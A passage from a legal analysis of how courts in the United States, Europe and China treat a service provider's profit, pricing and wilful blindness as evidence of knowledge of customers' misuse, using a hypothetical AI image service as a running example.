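Suppose two image services each earn $12,000 a month from abusive images. One takes a sample, finds 40 such images and traces the customers who made them. It now has specific knowledge and must drop those customers or risk liability under a rule like *Inwood*. The other takes no sample and keeps the money. If nobody there believes that abuse is highly probable, the company isn't wilfully blind, even if it is careless.

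YouTube's records show how this can penalise a conscientious employee. In March 2006, co-founder Jawed Karim reported that the site still carried episodes and clips of several well-known television shows. He noted that the law did not require YouTube to monitor content but recommended removing "blatantly illegal" material. Cabranes wrote that a jury could conclude from the report that Karim knew of specific infringements, evidence that would not have existed if he had never checked.

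Checking can also protect a provider, as it did eBay. The law firm Pattishall (2010) wrote that eBay might have been liable if it had done less, but complained that the decision gave little guidance on how much vigilance is enough.

The Second Circuit thought the market would also encourage eBay to look for fakes, because buyers who felt cheated might leave. In the last six weeks of 2004, 125 buyers complained about supposed Tiffany goods. The judges acknowledged in a footnote that eBay also had an incentive to let the sales continue, because it earned fees on undetected fakes. The market pressure is far weaker for a service that makes fake nudes, because the customer receives what he paid for and the injured person isn't a customer. She is also badly placed to send notices because she can't search the company's private output the way Tiffany could search eBay's public listings.

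The trial judge in *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. et al v eBay Inc* (S.D.N.Y. 2008) recognised that eBay might be able to police its site more efficiently than Tiffany could, but said that this did not matter under existing law and that any change was for policymakers.

The law could require providers to assess how people misuse their services. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risk of people using them to spread illegal content. A French commercial court went further in 2008, holding that eBay had a duty to prevent sales of counterfeits and awarding Louis Vuitton about €20 million, as the law firm Amster Rothstein & Ebenstein recounts. Under a duty to assess misuse, a provider that doesn't measure it breaks the rule whatever it suspected, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. But the image service would have to examine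 harmless pictures as well as abusive ones, which reduces everyone's privacy. Small companies would bear a larger burden relative to their income, and companies that expect their assessments to be used in court have a reason to write them vaguely.

Lawmakers could instead give providers credit for monitoring, for example by stopping plaintiffs from using a provider's own measurements to prove knowledge. This would have protected Karim's report, but it would also protect a company that measured the misuse, saw how much it earned from it and did nothing. Limiting the credit to providers that act on their findings would avoid this but cause more disputes about how much action is enough.

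A narrower rule would protect estimates of the overall share of misuse but not findings about identified customers. *Tiffany* already comes close to this rule for contributory infringement. An estimate could still count against a provider that advertises its service as safe. The Second Circuit sent Tiffany's false-advertising claim back to the trial court because eBay had promoted Tiffany goods when a sizeable proportion were fake.

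### Knowledge without purpose

Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but inducement also requires encouragement. Nobody disputed that Pentalpha knew the retailers were selling its fryers in America, and Alito described those as sales that Pentalpha had encouraged. Wilful blindness was used only to establish that Pentalpha knew the sales infringed a patent. A provider does not encourage its customers' conduct merely by avoiding learning about it. A manager who deletes logs may want the misuse to continue, or may be indifferent to it and afraid of lawsuits.

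Since *Cox*, wilful blindness probably can't establish copyright liability by substituting for knowledge. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the law professor Tyler Ochoa interprets *Cox* as rejecting the older test of knowledge and material contribution. Frankfurt Kurnit reads the *Grecco* ruling against Twitter to mean, at least provisionally, that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement. That reading is hard to reconcile with *Cox*, because it would leave a provider that avoided the facts worse off than one that knew them all along.

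Suppose some customers of the image service copy Tiffany's logo for fake packaging and others copy a cartoon character, and a manager deletes the logs to avoid learning who they are. Tiffany could use the deletion to help prove the knowledge that *Inwood* requires. The cartoon's owner would still need evidence that the company encouraged the copying or sold a service tailored to it.

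## Rules under which profit itself creates liability or a presumption

In the trademark and patent cases, income at most helped to show what a provider knew, but some other rules give it a fixed legal effect. Under American copyright law, a provider can be liable for profiting from infringement it knew nothing about, and European courts presume that someone who posts a link for profit knows whether the linked copy is lawful. These rules differ greatly in how closely the money must be connected to the wrong.

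### Dance halls and landlords

Vicarious copyright liability requires control over the infringement and a direct financial benefit from it. It grew out of the principle that employers answer for wrongs their employees commit at work. Judges drew on older cases in which a landlord who charged a fixed rent and didn't supervise his tenant was not liable for the tenant's infringement, while a dance-hall owner was liable for the band he hired, because he controlled the premises and the unlicensed songs brought in paying dancers. In 1963 the Second Circuit likened a department store chain to the dance-hall owner and held it liable for bootlegs sold by a record seller with a concession in its stores. The chain took 10 or 12 per cent of the seller's receipts. It earned the same percentage on legitimate records, but treating every sale alike, which helped Twitter and the gun makers, was no defence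 for the chain.

*Fonovisa Inc. v. Cherry Auction Inc* (Schroeder, 1996) dealt with a business that took no commission. Cherry Auction ran a swap meet, or flea market, in Fresno, California, and charged vendors a daily rent. The sheriff allegedly seized more than 38,000 counterfeit recordings there in 1991 and found vendors still selling counterfeits a year later. The Ninth Circuit rejected Cherry Auction's comparison of itself to a landlord, because the company could expel any vendor for any reason and also collected money for entry, parking and food from people who came to buy cheap counterfeits. The recordings were a "draw" for customers, and that was enough to state a claim.

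### When a flat fee counts

Proving that infringing material draws customers is much harder than alleging it. The science fiction writer Harlan Ellison sued America Online (AOL) because its subscribers could read pirated copies of his stories in an online discussion group. The trial judge ruled for AOL, partly because the group was a small part of what AOL offered. On appeal, Pregerson (2004) rejected that reason in *Ellison v. Robertson*, holding that the benefit need not be a substantial share of the defendant's income, but the infringement must cause it. The infringing material must attract subscribers, not be "just an added benefit" to people who would have subscribed anyway.

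Ellison lost on this point. He had no evidence that anyone had joined AOL for the pirated stories, or had cancelled because AOL blocked the group after he sued. Pregerson also cited a 1998 Senate report, which said that flat periodic fees ordinarily are not a direct benefit from infringement but can become one "where the value of the service lies in providing access to infringing material."

In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit applied the same reasoning after a full trial. The trial judge had relied on messages in which Cox staff weighed a subscriber's payments before deciding whether to disconnect him. One read, "[H]e pays 317.63 a month." The appeals court held that the messages showed only that Cox profited from selling internet access, because it would have collected the same fees if every subscriber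 had stopped infringing.

The court was in effect looking for revenue from the misuse, but Cox's message was about what Cox would lose by disconnecting the customer. Internal documents often report the cost of enforcement, which is easy to mistake for income from the misuse.

Sony had other evidence. About 13% of the traffic on Cox's network came from peer-to-peer file sharing, and more than 99% of that sharing infringed copyright. Households with 20 or more infringement notices also paid Cox more a month, on average, than those with one or two. But large households and people who stream a lot of films also pay more for faster connections, and Sony's expert did not claim to know why any customer had bought one.

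In its petition for Supreme Court review of this ruling, Sony Music Entertainment (2024) argued that a "draw" broad enough to cover pirated records at a swap meet also covered music stolen through Cox. The comparison is weak, because many shoppers might skip a swap meet that had no bargains, but few households would give up the internet if they could no longer pirate songs. Cox Communications (2024) replied that the appeals courts did not disagree about online services. The Supreme Court refused to hear Sony's petition and took only the contributory claim. That left the vicarious ruling in place, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* points out, although a refusal to hear a case does not endorse the decision below.

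The Fourth Circuit remarked that no evidence showed customers choosing Cox for its leniency towards infringers, which leaves future plaintiffs room to offer such evidence. Sotomayor's hypothetical subscriber, whose last provider cut him off for piracy, might choose his next provider because it is lenient. His fee could then be a direct financial benefit to that provider, even though the provider would not be contributorily liable. The copyright owner would still have to prove control, which the Fourth Circuit did not consider.

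### Payment for each output

The image service in the opening example earns 30 cents from each picture, so it has a more direct interest in infringement than Cox had. It also has more control, because it produces the picture with its own model and could refuse the request. If 40,000 pictures a month copied cartoon characters, the $12,000 the service earned from them would probably satisfy the financial requirement, because the share of total income does not matter.

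Music publishers made a similar argument against Anthropic, alleging that its Claude models reproduced their song lyrics. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the court accepted in March 2025 that payment for each prompt and each output could be a direct financial benefit, but it dismissed the vicarious claim. The publishers amended their complaint, and Judge Eumi Lee let it proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). Anthropic's only objection to the vicarious claim was that the publishers had not alleged a direct financial interest in the infringement of their own works. Lee pointed to the alleged payments and thought it plausible that the lyrics drew customers.

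No court later tested the payment theory with evidence in that case. *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (N.D. Cal. 2026) records that the publishers asked to drop both their contributory and vicarious claims for good in April 2026, a month after *Cox*.

Even when customers pay per output, it can be unclear how much revenue misuse caused. Suppose a customer of the image service buys 100 credits for $30 and spends four of them on pictures of a film character. If the service had refused those four requests, she might have spent the credits on book covers instead, and the company would have lost nothing. But if she had bought the pack only for the film character, the company would have lost the whole $30. Multiplying the number of infringing images by the price can therefore overestimate or underestimate the revenue from misuse.

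When a provider charges a flat subscription, the plaintiff has to prove that the infringing material draws customers. Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review* reports that the studios suing Midjourney, which sells subscriptions in tiers, accuse it of using pictures of their characters to win new customers and to persuade existing ones to upgrade. If the studios prove this, the marketing will be evidence of a draw as well as of inducement, since a company usually advertises what it expects people to pay for. Figures on cancellations after Midjourney blocked a character would be stronger evidence of a draw.

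Strike 3 and Counterlife, two owners of adult films, argued a more ambitious theory before Judge Lee in 2026. They allege that Meta used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download at least 2,396 of their films to train AI models. Meta answers that employees, contractors or visitors could have downloaded them for personal use. The film companies argue in the alternative that Meta is vicariously liable for its employees' downloads and benefited from them because it expects between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in AI revenue by 2035.

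Meta objected that this income had no demonstrated connection to the films. Lee accepted the theory for now in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026). She compared Meta to Napster, whose library attracted more users as it grew, and reasoned that more and better training data would attract people to Meta's models. The comparison seems strained, because Napster's users came for the songs, while Meta's customers may never see anything recognisable from the films. At trial the film companies would need evidence that a model trained without their work would attract fewer customers, and the trillion-dollar forecast isn't evidence of that.

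Lee rejected the argument that Meta had benefited by avoiding licence fees. Almost every infringer avoids a fee, so counting the saving would make the financial requirement nearly meaningless, even though money saved is worth as much as money earned.

### Benefiting from a trafficking venture

The American sex-trafficking statute also makes a benefit an element of the claim, but the requirement is much easier to meet. Under section 1595 of the federal criminal code, a victim may sue anyone who "knowingly benefits" from "participation in a venture" that the person "knew or should have known" has engaged in trafficking. The benefit can be money or anything else of value.

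G.G., a plaintiff in *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), was 13 when a trafficker advertised her on Backpage, a classified-advertising site. She and her mother sued Salesforce, which sold Backpage software for managing its customers. They alleged that Salesforce had adapted the software to Backpage's needs and repeatedly advised the company as it grew, although Backpage's role in trafficking was already public knowledge. Salesforce replied that it had sold ordinary business software, had taken no part in trafficking and had not known about G.G.

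The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, voted two to one to let the claim continue. It held that the venture could be Backpage's whole business, so Salesforce didn't have to know about this particular girl. Backpage's payments for the software satisfied the benefit requirement, even though Salesforce earned no commission on the advertisements. The majority gave more weight to the long, tailored business relationship than to the payments as a sign of participation.

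The Eleventh Circuit had taken a narrower view of participation in *Doe v. Red Roof Inns* (2021). Four women sued hotel companies whose franchised hotels had rented rooms to traffickers. The companies received royalties on room revenue, so their income rose with those rentals. The women still lost, because collecting royalties and noticing signs of trafficking did not mean the companies had joined a common undertaking with the traffickers.

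The victims also lost in *Doe v. Reddit* (2022), but under a stricter test. Users had posted sexual images of the plaintiffs as children on Reddit, a site of user-run forums. Section 230 would normally have blocked their claims, but Congress made an exception in 2018 for some trafficking suits. The Ninth Circuit held that the exception applies only if the website's own conduct violated the criminal trafficking statute, which requires a knowing and active contribution. The plaintiffs had alleged, at most, that Reddit turned a blind eye. The court also found no connection between the images and Reddit's income beyond the advertising Reddit sold on all its popular forums.

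Salesforce did not face that stricter test because the Seventh Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the company. The two results are therefore weak evidence of whether a software fee is worse than advertising income. Nearly every commercial supplier receives some payment, so the benefit requirement excludes few of them. Most disputes under the statute are about participation and knowledge.

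### Links and uploads in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union has treated profit as a reason to presume knowledge. In *GS Media* (2016), a Dutch news site had posted links to leaked photographs that the publisher of *Playboy* owned. Copyright infringement by linking depends on whether the poster knew, or ought to have known, that the linked copy was unlawful. The Court held that anyone who posts links for profit can be expected to check them first, so judges should presume this knowledge unless the poster disproves it. If the poster does not seek profit, there is no presumption, and the copyright owner has to prove that the poster knew or should have known.

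GS Media kept posting links after the publisher had told it that the photographs were unauthorised. The presumption of knowledge matters more when no one has sent a warning. In 2016 a court in Hamburg applied it to a man who sold teaching materials on his website and had linked to an altered photograph on another site. He earned nothing from the link, but the court held that running the website for profit was enough. A year later, Germany's highest civil court refused to apply the presumption to an image search engine, which can't be expected to check every picture its software finds.

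In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice considered providers whose users upload the material. A music producer had sued YouTube, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran the file-storage service Uploaded. The Court held that a provider does not communicate the works to the public just by running the platform. It does communicate them if it contributes deliberately, for example by leaving a specific illegal upload in place after learning of it. A provider can also be liable if it knows in general that users are infringing and fails to take the technical measures expected of a diligent operator.

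The Court refused to infer deliberate involvement from a wish to make a profit because, it reasoned, charging for a service does not mean consenting to its unlawful use. It also declined to extend the *GS Media* presumption to these providers. But it said that a financial model that encourages users to share works illegally can be evidence that the provider knowingly promotes such sharing. Cyando paid uploaders up to €40 for every 1,000 downloads. These payments could reward people for uploading popular films and books that they didn't own, but they would also reward a musician who uploaded her own songs. The Court left the German judges to decide what the payments showed.

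The two decisions are consistent if profit is a reason to impose a duty to check rather than proof of a guilty mind. Someone who posts a link has chosen it and can look at what it leads to. YouTube's users choose the videos and upload too many for its staff to examine one by one, so presuming that YouTube knows what is in each would impose a duty it could not meet. For large sharing sites, a 2019 directive now replaces much of this test. It covers only services that organise and promote their users' uploads for profit.

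An AI image service falls between the two. The customer chooses the subject, as an uploader does, but the company can screen each request before its model generates an image. Checking is therefore more practical than for a search engine, though software will sometimes miss a protected character.

### The Chinese duty of care

China's Supreme People's Court makes the most explicit distinction between kinds of income. Under Article 11 of its 2012 rules on online copyright disputes, a provider that gains direct economic benefit from a user's work, performance or recording has a higher duty of care regarding infringement by that user. Direct benefit includes income from advertisements placed on particular works and other income specifically connected to them, but not general advertising or service fees. Under the higher duty, judges expect more precautions and can more easily find that the provider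 should have known about the infringement, though liability is not automatic.

Chinese courts have begun to decide how much care AI image platforms owe. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In the first, the Guangzhou Internet Court found in February 2024 that a platform had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character, because its service drew Ultraman when users typed the name. The platform was liable for making the images itself, not for failing to prevent infringement by users. The court ordered it to block such images and pay 10,000 yuan, then about $1,400.

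The second platform let users train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches a general image model to reproduce a particular character or style. A user uploaded Ultraman pictures, trained an add-on and published it for others. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement because it should have known about the infringement and had not taken the necessary measures. The court awarded 30,000 yuan, and the ruling was upheld on appeal in December 2024.

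A Shanghai court reached the opposite result on similar facts in November 2025. A user had trained and published an add-on for Medusa, a character in an animated series. The court held the user liable but found that the platform had not infringed directly and had taken reasonable care. In Ma and colleagues' account, the Hangzhou and Shanghai results differ because of what the platforms should have known and what precautions they took, rather than how much either earned.

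Revenue would matter more under Article 11 if a platform charged for the add-on itself. A monthly membership that covers all the platform's tools looks like a general service fee, whereas a charge for downloading the Medusa add-on, or a percentage of its creator's earnings from it, is tied specifically to the character. A platform that took such a percentage would have to meet a higher standard of care than one that charged only for membership.

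### What a presumption costs

The same price can have a different effect under each rule:

| Rule | 30 cents for every image | Flat monthly fee | Extra charge for one character |
|---|---|---|---|
| American vicarious liability | Probably a direct benefit from each infringing image | A benefit only if infringement draws or keeps subscribers | Probably a direct benefit |
| *GS Media*, if the company posts links | Presumed knowledge | Presumed knowledge | Presumed knowledge |
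| *YouTube and Cyando*, if users share images on the site | No inference from profit alone | No inference from profit alone | Possible evidence that the company promotes infringement |
| China's Article 11 | Probably a general service fee | General service fee | Higher duty of care |

The case for rules like these is that victims rarely have access to a provider's records. If the law presumes knowledge, the provider has to produce evidence of what it checked, which is easier than making a victim prove that it checked nothing. Vicarious liability goes further and applies whatever the provider's managers knew or intended. Because ignorance is no defence, it can also give a provider a reason to prevent misuse that it has never measured.

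The cost of a presumption depends on how many honest providers it covers. Applied to 1,000 image companies, the illustrative figures used earlier give 100 that intend the misuse and 900 that do not. All of them earn money, so a presumption of intent based on profit would cover all 100 but also require the other 900 to clear themselves. If each of the 900 spent $20,000 on lawyers, the total would be $18 million. A presumption based on an extra charge for the undressing feature would cover only 60 of the 100, but it would also cover just 45 of the 900, reducing the total to $900,000.

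Presuming intent from profit alone therefore can't be justified as an inference about what companies want. The presumption in *GS Media* is easier to justify because it concerns knowledge of something that a business could have checked and arguably should have. But the Hamburg ruling read "for profit" broadly enough to place a man who sold teaching materials under the same duty as a large news site. A small seller may respond by not linking at all, which deprives readers of links and does little to reduce piracy.

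Rules that depend on the form of payment have a different weakness, because providers can try to avoid them by changing how they charge. An image service worried about vicarious liability could replace its 30-cent charge with a monthly subscription and keep generating the same pictures. American courts can still count the subscription if infringement draws customers, but then the copyright owner has to find out why people subscribed. A platform could similarly avoid Article 11 by dropping the charge for the Medusa add-on and raising its membership fee.

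## How Chinese criminal law infers knowledge from price and profit

In Chinese copyright cases, income tied to a particular work raises a provider's duty of care. In criminal cases, courts use price and income to decide whether a provider knew that its customers were committing crimes.

### The aiding offence

China's legislature created the crime of assisting information network criminal activities (the aiding offence) in August 2015. Xie Tiantian's article on how courts find knowledge in these cases, *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪“主观明知”认定规则检视* (2026), quotes Article 287-2 of the Criminal Law, which defines the offence. The defendant must know that someone else is using an information network to commit a crime, and must give that crime technical support, such as internet access, server hosting or storage, or other help, such as advertising or payment services. The circumstances must also be serious. The maximum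 sentence is three years in prison, according to China Daily's *Guideline targets cybercrime enablers* (2025).

Under Article 287-2, a provider can be guilty without wanting the crime to succeed. Louis Lauria knew what some of his telephone subscribers did and tolerated it, so he would have had the state of mind the article requires.

The legislature wanted to reach helpers whom the ordinary law of complicity missed. An online helper, as Qin (2022) explains, may serve many unidentified people and have little contact with any of them, whereas a traditional accomplice helps a particular person and shares a plan with him. Money was also part of the reason, since helpers in many online frauds earn more than anyone else in the chain, according to a commentary on the 2015 amendment cited in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的适用困境及其克服* (Yu and Chen, 2025).

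Prosecutors found knowledge hard to prove because fraud gangs divide their work among strangers, so a person who sells them server space or a bank account may not know what crime it will be used for. Xie adds that people who help for money usually don't care. Indifference doesn't amount to knowledge, so prosecutors needed another way to prove it.

### Seven signs of knowledge

China's Supreme People's Court and Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution service, issued the *Interpretation on Several Issues Concerning the Application of the Law* (2019), which took effect that November. Article 11 (unrelated to the copyright rule of the same number) lists facts from which a court may find that the defendant knew, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Most of these facts have counterparts in the cases and examples already discussed.

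| Fact listed in Article 11 | Comparable fact elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Carrying on after a regulator's warning | The Bureau of Narcotics warned Direct Sales about convicted doctors |
| Failing to perform a legal duty of management after receiving a report | Twitter allegedly ignored a photographer's takedown notices |
| A clearly abnormal price or method of dealing | An English landlord charged a prostitute a grossly inflated rent |
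| Supplying programs, tools or other help made specifically for unlawful use | A wire service sold racing information that only illegal bookmakers needed |
| Frequently using hidden connections, encryption, data destruction or false identities to escape supervision or investigation | A manager deletes the image service's records after two schools complain |
| Helping others to escape supervision or investigation | Linda Hamilton took the cheques for a burglar's stolen goods |
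| Any other fact sufficient to show knowledge | None; this is a catch-all |

An American court would usually want several such facts together, and would often require purpose as well. Under Article 11, one can be enough.

An abnormal price is better evidence of knowledge than income alone because it is judged against what other customers pay. Suppose a hosting company rents a server to most customers for $50 a month, but charges one customer $500 for the same server, takes payment in cryptocurrency and never asks for a name. Honest customers seldom pay ten times the going rate, so the company has good reason to think this one is hiding something. The inference would be weaker if the customer used far more bandwidth or had a history of unpaid bills. If the company charged everyone $50, a court could not infer knowledge from the price, however much the company earned, so a general profit motive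 does not count as evidence under this rule.

Whether a price looks abnormal depends largely on which market the court uses for comparison. The image service's 30 cents is an ordinary price among undressing sites. If every seller in an unlawful market charges about the same, the price can stand out only against the prices of lawful services, and even then it may not. The fourth fact on the list would be more useful against a site that only undresses people, because it concerns what the tool is for.

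An abnormal price can also prove less than the statute requires. Someone who accepts 500 yuan, about $70, for a bank account that cost nothing to open probably suspects that the buyer is doing something wrong, but that is not the same as knowing that another person is using a network to commit a crime. That suspicion alone would not amount to wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*, but under Article 11 the price can be enough to infer knowledge.

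### Income as a measure of seriousness

The crime requires serious circumstances, which Article 12 of the same interpretation defines. According to Yu and Chen, the list includes the number of people the defendant helped, the payments processed and the defendant's illegal gains, and it ends with another catch-all. The 2019 text sets the threshold for illegal gains at 10,000 yuan, about $1,400.

Income here is a measure of how serious the conduct was, not evidence of what the defendant knew. The threshold is also low. If the image service earned $12,000 a month from customers who used it to commit crimes, it would pass the threshold in four days, although a start-up with ten such customers might never reach it.

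Prosecutors normally have to prove that the person the defendant helped committed a crime. If they cannot do so for practical reasons, Article 12 still allows a conviction when the payments, advertising funds or illegal gains reach five times the ordinary threshold, or when the consequences were especially serious. For illegal gains, the higher threshold is 50,000 yuan. A large total suggests that somebody was committing crimes on a large scale, but it could also come from many customers whose offences were each too small to prosecute.

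### From two judgments to 23,522

Xie divides the history of the knowledge rule into five stages. In the first, from 2015 to 2019, courts applied the statute strictly and seldom used it. A legal database held two judgments from 2015 and 194 from 2019. In one case from this period, prosecutors showed that a man who maintained unauthorised game servers knew the business was unlawful.

The second stage began with Article 11. Its drafters explained in a commentary that courts could also infer knowledge from services that people don't need in normal life. For example, a person caught withdrawing cash with bank cards in several people's names would have to explain why. In model cases that the Supreme People's Court published at about the same time, it was enough that the defendants knew a payment channel or a bank card "might" be used for a crime.

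In October 2020 the government launched a national campaign against the sale of bank and phone cards to fraudsters. During this third stage, officials told courts to consider the defendant's understanding, history and trading partners along with the listed facts. They also published a case in which two people sold about 475 phone cards for more than 120,000 yuan, and fraudsters used the cards to steal more than 2 million yuan. Xie argues that the case turned quantity, profit and traced fraud money into new grounds for inferring knowledge.

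In the fourth stage, from 2021, a new official opinion set numerical thresholds, treating dealing in five bank accounts or 20 phone cards as serious. Courts began to convict people who had sold only their own accounts or cards. One man who sold nine bank cards went to prison for 22 months. In the fifth stage, which began in 2024, officials partly retreated by allowing courts and prosecutors to spare some students, minors and people whom gangs had tricked.

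The number of judgments rose to 3,402 in 2020 and 23,522 in 2021, and was still 13,069 in 2024. Xie attributes the rise largely to the knowledge rule, but the timing suggests that the campaign mattered more. Article 11 had been in force for over eleven months when the campaign began on 10 October 2020. Courts issued 741 judgments in 2020 before that date, already several times the 2019 rate, and another 2,661 by the end of the year. According to Xie's field research, police forces also had targets for these cases. A looser rule of proof makes such targets easier to meet, so the two causes are hard to separate.

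### Reasoning backwards from the crime

Xie's main objection is that courts came to reason backwards, inferring a defendant's knowledge from the fact that the defendant had supplied a bank card and fraud money had passed through it. A court in Guangzhou rejected this reasoning, holding that victims' statements and bank records prove how much money the victims lost but have no bearing on what the cardholder knew.

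The Guangzhou court was right as a matter of evidence. Police usually find cardholders by following stolen money, so nearly every defendant's card has received some. As evidence of knowledge, that money has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a cardholder who knew and one who was deceived would have the same bank records. Even a very large sum adds little, since a person who has handed over a card can't see what passes through it.

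Courts sometimes relied on small profits in place of evidence about what the defendant knew. One defendant, Xiong, sold a bank card and a phone card for 500 yuan. About 15.5 million yuan then moved through the account, at least 500,000 of it from fraud. The court noted that Xiong had signed a bank notice about the legal consequences of selling an account but still wanted the "easy" 500 yuan, and sentenced Xiong to 14 months in prison. Another defendant, Cao, received 1,500 yuan for a card that her daughter had asked her to open for a friend. The court inferred that Cao sought illegal gain, partly because gambling sites had used the card from the start.

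Xiong's 500 yuan is some evidence of knowledge, because honest buyers have little reason to pay for a stranger's bank account. By the same reasoning, helping a relative for nothing should make knowledge less likely, but courts did not give unpaid defendants that benefit. A man named Chen lent his card to his cousin's husband, and the court confirmed that he received nothing. It still convicted him, because seven fraud victims had paid about 220,000 yuan into the account.

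Xie took these cases from a search of 18,504 judgments issued up to July 2023. The parties genuinely disputed knowledge and the court responded in only 146 of them. Xie sorts all 146 by kind of overreach and finds that in 98 the court stretched Article 11 to new facts, such as the defendant having seen an anti-fraud video on a phone. The sample is good evidence of how courts overreach, but not of how often, because Xie's classification has no category for judgments that handled knowledge correctly.

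Article 11's drafters called it a presumption, but Xie argues that it only lists evidence from which a judge "may" infer knowledge. Under a true presumption, the judge must treat knowledge as proved once a listed fact is established, and the defendant must then disprove it, in Xie's view beyond reasonable doubt. Under Xie's reading of Article 11, the defendant only needs to raise a reasonable doubt. The Supreme People's Court's *Judicial interpretations on several information networks-related crimes issued* (2019) likewise describes situations in which knowledge "can be inferred".

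Chen Liwen (2025), in *论帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪中的“明知”*, argues that presuming knowledge is necessary because knowledge is hard to prove and the offence would otherwise fail in its purpose. Chen adds that courts should limit when and how they use the presumption and provide a way to correct mistakes. The difference between the two views matters most to a defendant who has no evidence. If the hosting company can no longer find out why it charged one customer $500 three years ago, it could lose under a presumption but would still have a chance under Xie's reading, because the judge would have to be convinced that the price showed knowledge.

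### What the 2025 Opinions changed

On 28 July 2025, China's highest court, its prosecution service and the Ministry of Public Security issued joint Opinions on the aiding offence, in 16 articles. According to Lexis China's *Three Authorities Issue Opinions to Combat Assistance in Cybercrimes* (2025), courts should consider all the circumstances and avoid convicting on objective facts alone. Under Article 5, as Xie describes it, courts should be cautious in finding knowledge. The Opinions also unify earlier standards for what counts as serious in cases involving bank and phone cards. Officials had acknowledged that some courts convicted based on the number of cards without checking whether fraud money had reached those cards.

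The Opinions are harsher towards organisers. China Daily reports that they add seven serious circumstances, including using deepfakes and other AI to facilitate cybercrime and supplying technical support across borders. Recruiting minors, students or elderly people also counts as serious. The use of AI affects only how serious the offence is. A voice-cloning company that fraudsters use would still be innocent if nobody there knew about them, but if somebody did know, prosecutors might not need to prove how much the company earned.

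Low earnings can count in a defendant's favour. A Shanghai student persuaded another student and a minor to rent out three bank cards, which he used in a fraud that brought in 570,000 yuan. Prosecutors treated the two cardholders leniently because they had taken part only briefly, made little money and confessed.

Xie would go further, prosecuting only the organised trade and letting administrative authorities deal with people who sell a single card. Xie illustrates stronger proof with a technician named Cai, who had advertised tools for online crime. After a fraud gang contacted him, he supplied it with software and technical testing, and its members repeatedly paid him in a cryptocurrency. These payments connect Cai to particular criminals and to a product he had promoted for crime, so they are far better evidence than Xiong's 500 yuan.

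Other scholars question whether the offence should exist. Jing (2025), in *On the Normative Attribute of the Offence of Aiding Cyber-related Criminal Activities*, describes widespread concern that it has become a catch-all, and says that the debate has gradually shifted from its nature to its abolition. Policy may be moving towards prevention instead. The draft *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law* (2026), published for comment in January, would give telecom, financial and internet providers legal duties to prevent cybercrime.

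### Everyday services

Most people convicted of the aiding offence sold bank or phone cards, but the statute's examples are ordinary commercial services. Chinese scholars, drawing on German and Japanese theory, debate whether such neutral assistance should be criminal when the supplier knows a customer is misusing it.

Yu and Chen recount an objection to punishing ordinary services that help crime, which is similar to Justice Thomas's warning about telephone companies. The objection is that a rule covering help given to unspecified people would impose unsuitable duties on network businesses and hold back technology. Requiring serious circumstances doesn't solve this, because a big hosting company passes any volume threshold through its size alone. The counterargument is that a crime can depend on an ordinary service, as when a fraud gang needs a server to run a fake shopping site.

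Yu and Chen propose grading services by how closely they are connected to the crime. Server hosting and internet access have a strong connection because the crime can't proceed without them, payment processing has a partial one, and advertising has a weak one because the criminal could easily buy it elsewhere. This puts hosting and access companies in the group closest to the crime, even though they are among the most neutral businesses, selling the same service to everybody. The grading is also doubtful for hosting, since a gang can rent another server about as easily as it can buy another advertisement.

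Their proposal therefore still depends on knowledge. They would require a helper to understand both how the service contributes to the crime and that it damages the legal order, and would assume that a helper unaware of this damage did not know. In *网络空间中犯罪帮助行为的类型化*, Deng studied published judgments and found no clear standard for knowledge. Deng also sorts help by how much it advances the crime, and would keep the knowledge requirement for the aiding offence.

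Under Article 11, courts can infer knowledge partly from price. A supplier that charges a criminal the normal rate for a normal service is doing ordinary business, while an abnormal price suggests a special arrangement. The Court drew a similar distinction in *Taamneh* when it found that the platforms had given ISIS no special treatment. But equal treatment protects a supplier less in China, where a hosting company that charges everybody $50 can still meet Article 11's first condition by ignoring a regulator's warning, or its second by neglecting an existing legal duty after receiving a report.

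### Kuaibo and technical neutrality

The best-known Chinese case on neutral technology did not involve the aiding offence, because the conduct predated the statute. Kuaibo, also known as QVOD, was a Shenzhen company that gave away a popular video player. Website operators published videos with its software, and viewers watched them with the player. When enough people requested a video, Kuaibo's own servers stored a copy and supplied it to later viewers to speed up delivery.

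Officials in Beijing seized four of these servers in 2013. Police examined 29,841 video files from them and classified 21,251, about 71%, as obscene. In September 2016 the Haidian District People's Court convicted Kuaibo and four executives of disseminating obscene materials for profit. It fined the company 10 million yuan and sentenced the founder, Wang Xin, to three and a half years in prison.

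Kuaibo's lawyers argued that the company supplied a neutral tool, that other people had uploaded the videos and that nobody paid Kuaibo to watch them. The court accepted that technology can be neutral but held that this did not excuse how the company had used it. Regulators had already penalised Kuaibo, and a filter it installed in response soon fell out of use, so its managers knew about the problem. Its servers also stored and delivered the videos, so it did more than supply software.

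Kuaibo earned its money mainly from advertising and from bundling other companies' programs with its player. The Haidian court held that this indirect income satisfied the requirement of a purpose of profit, because the managers knew that obscene videos attracted users and let the videos keep circulating. In *Grokster*, advertising income was not enough by itself to prove intent. The Haidian court did not need to infer intent from advertising income alone, because it had evidence of knowledge from the regulators' warnings and of active involvement from the servers. It used the advertising income to establish the purpose of profit, which was a separate element of the crime.

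### Alien Chat

Alien Chat was a companion app that let users talk with AI characters and was marketed to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. Two developers in Shanghai created it in May 2023 and released it on app stores the next month. They connected it to a large language model run by a foreign company, without the security assessment or registration that Chinese rules require.

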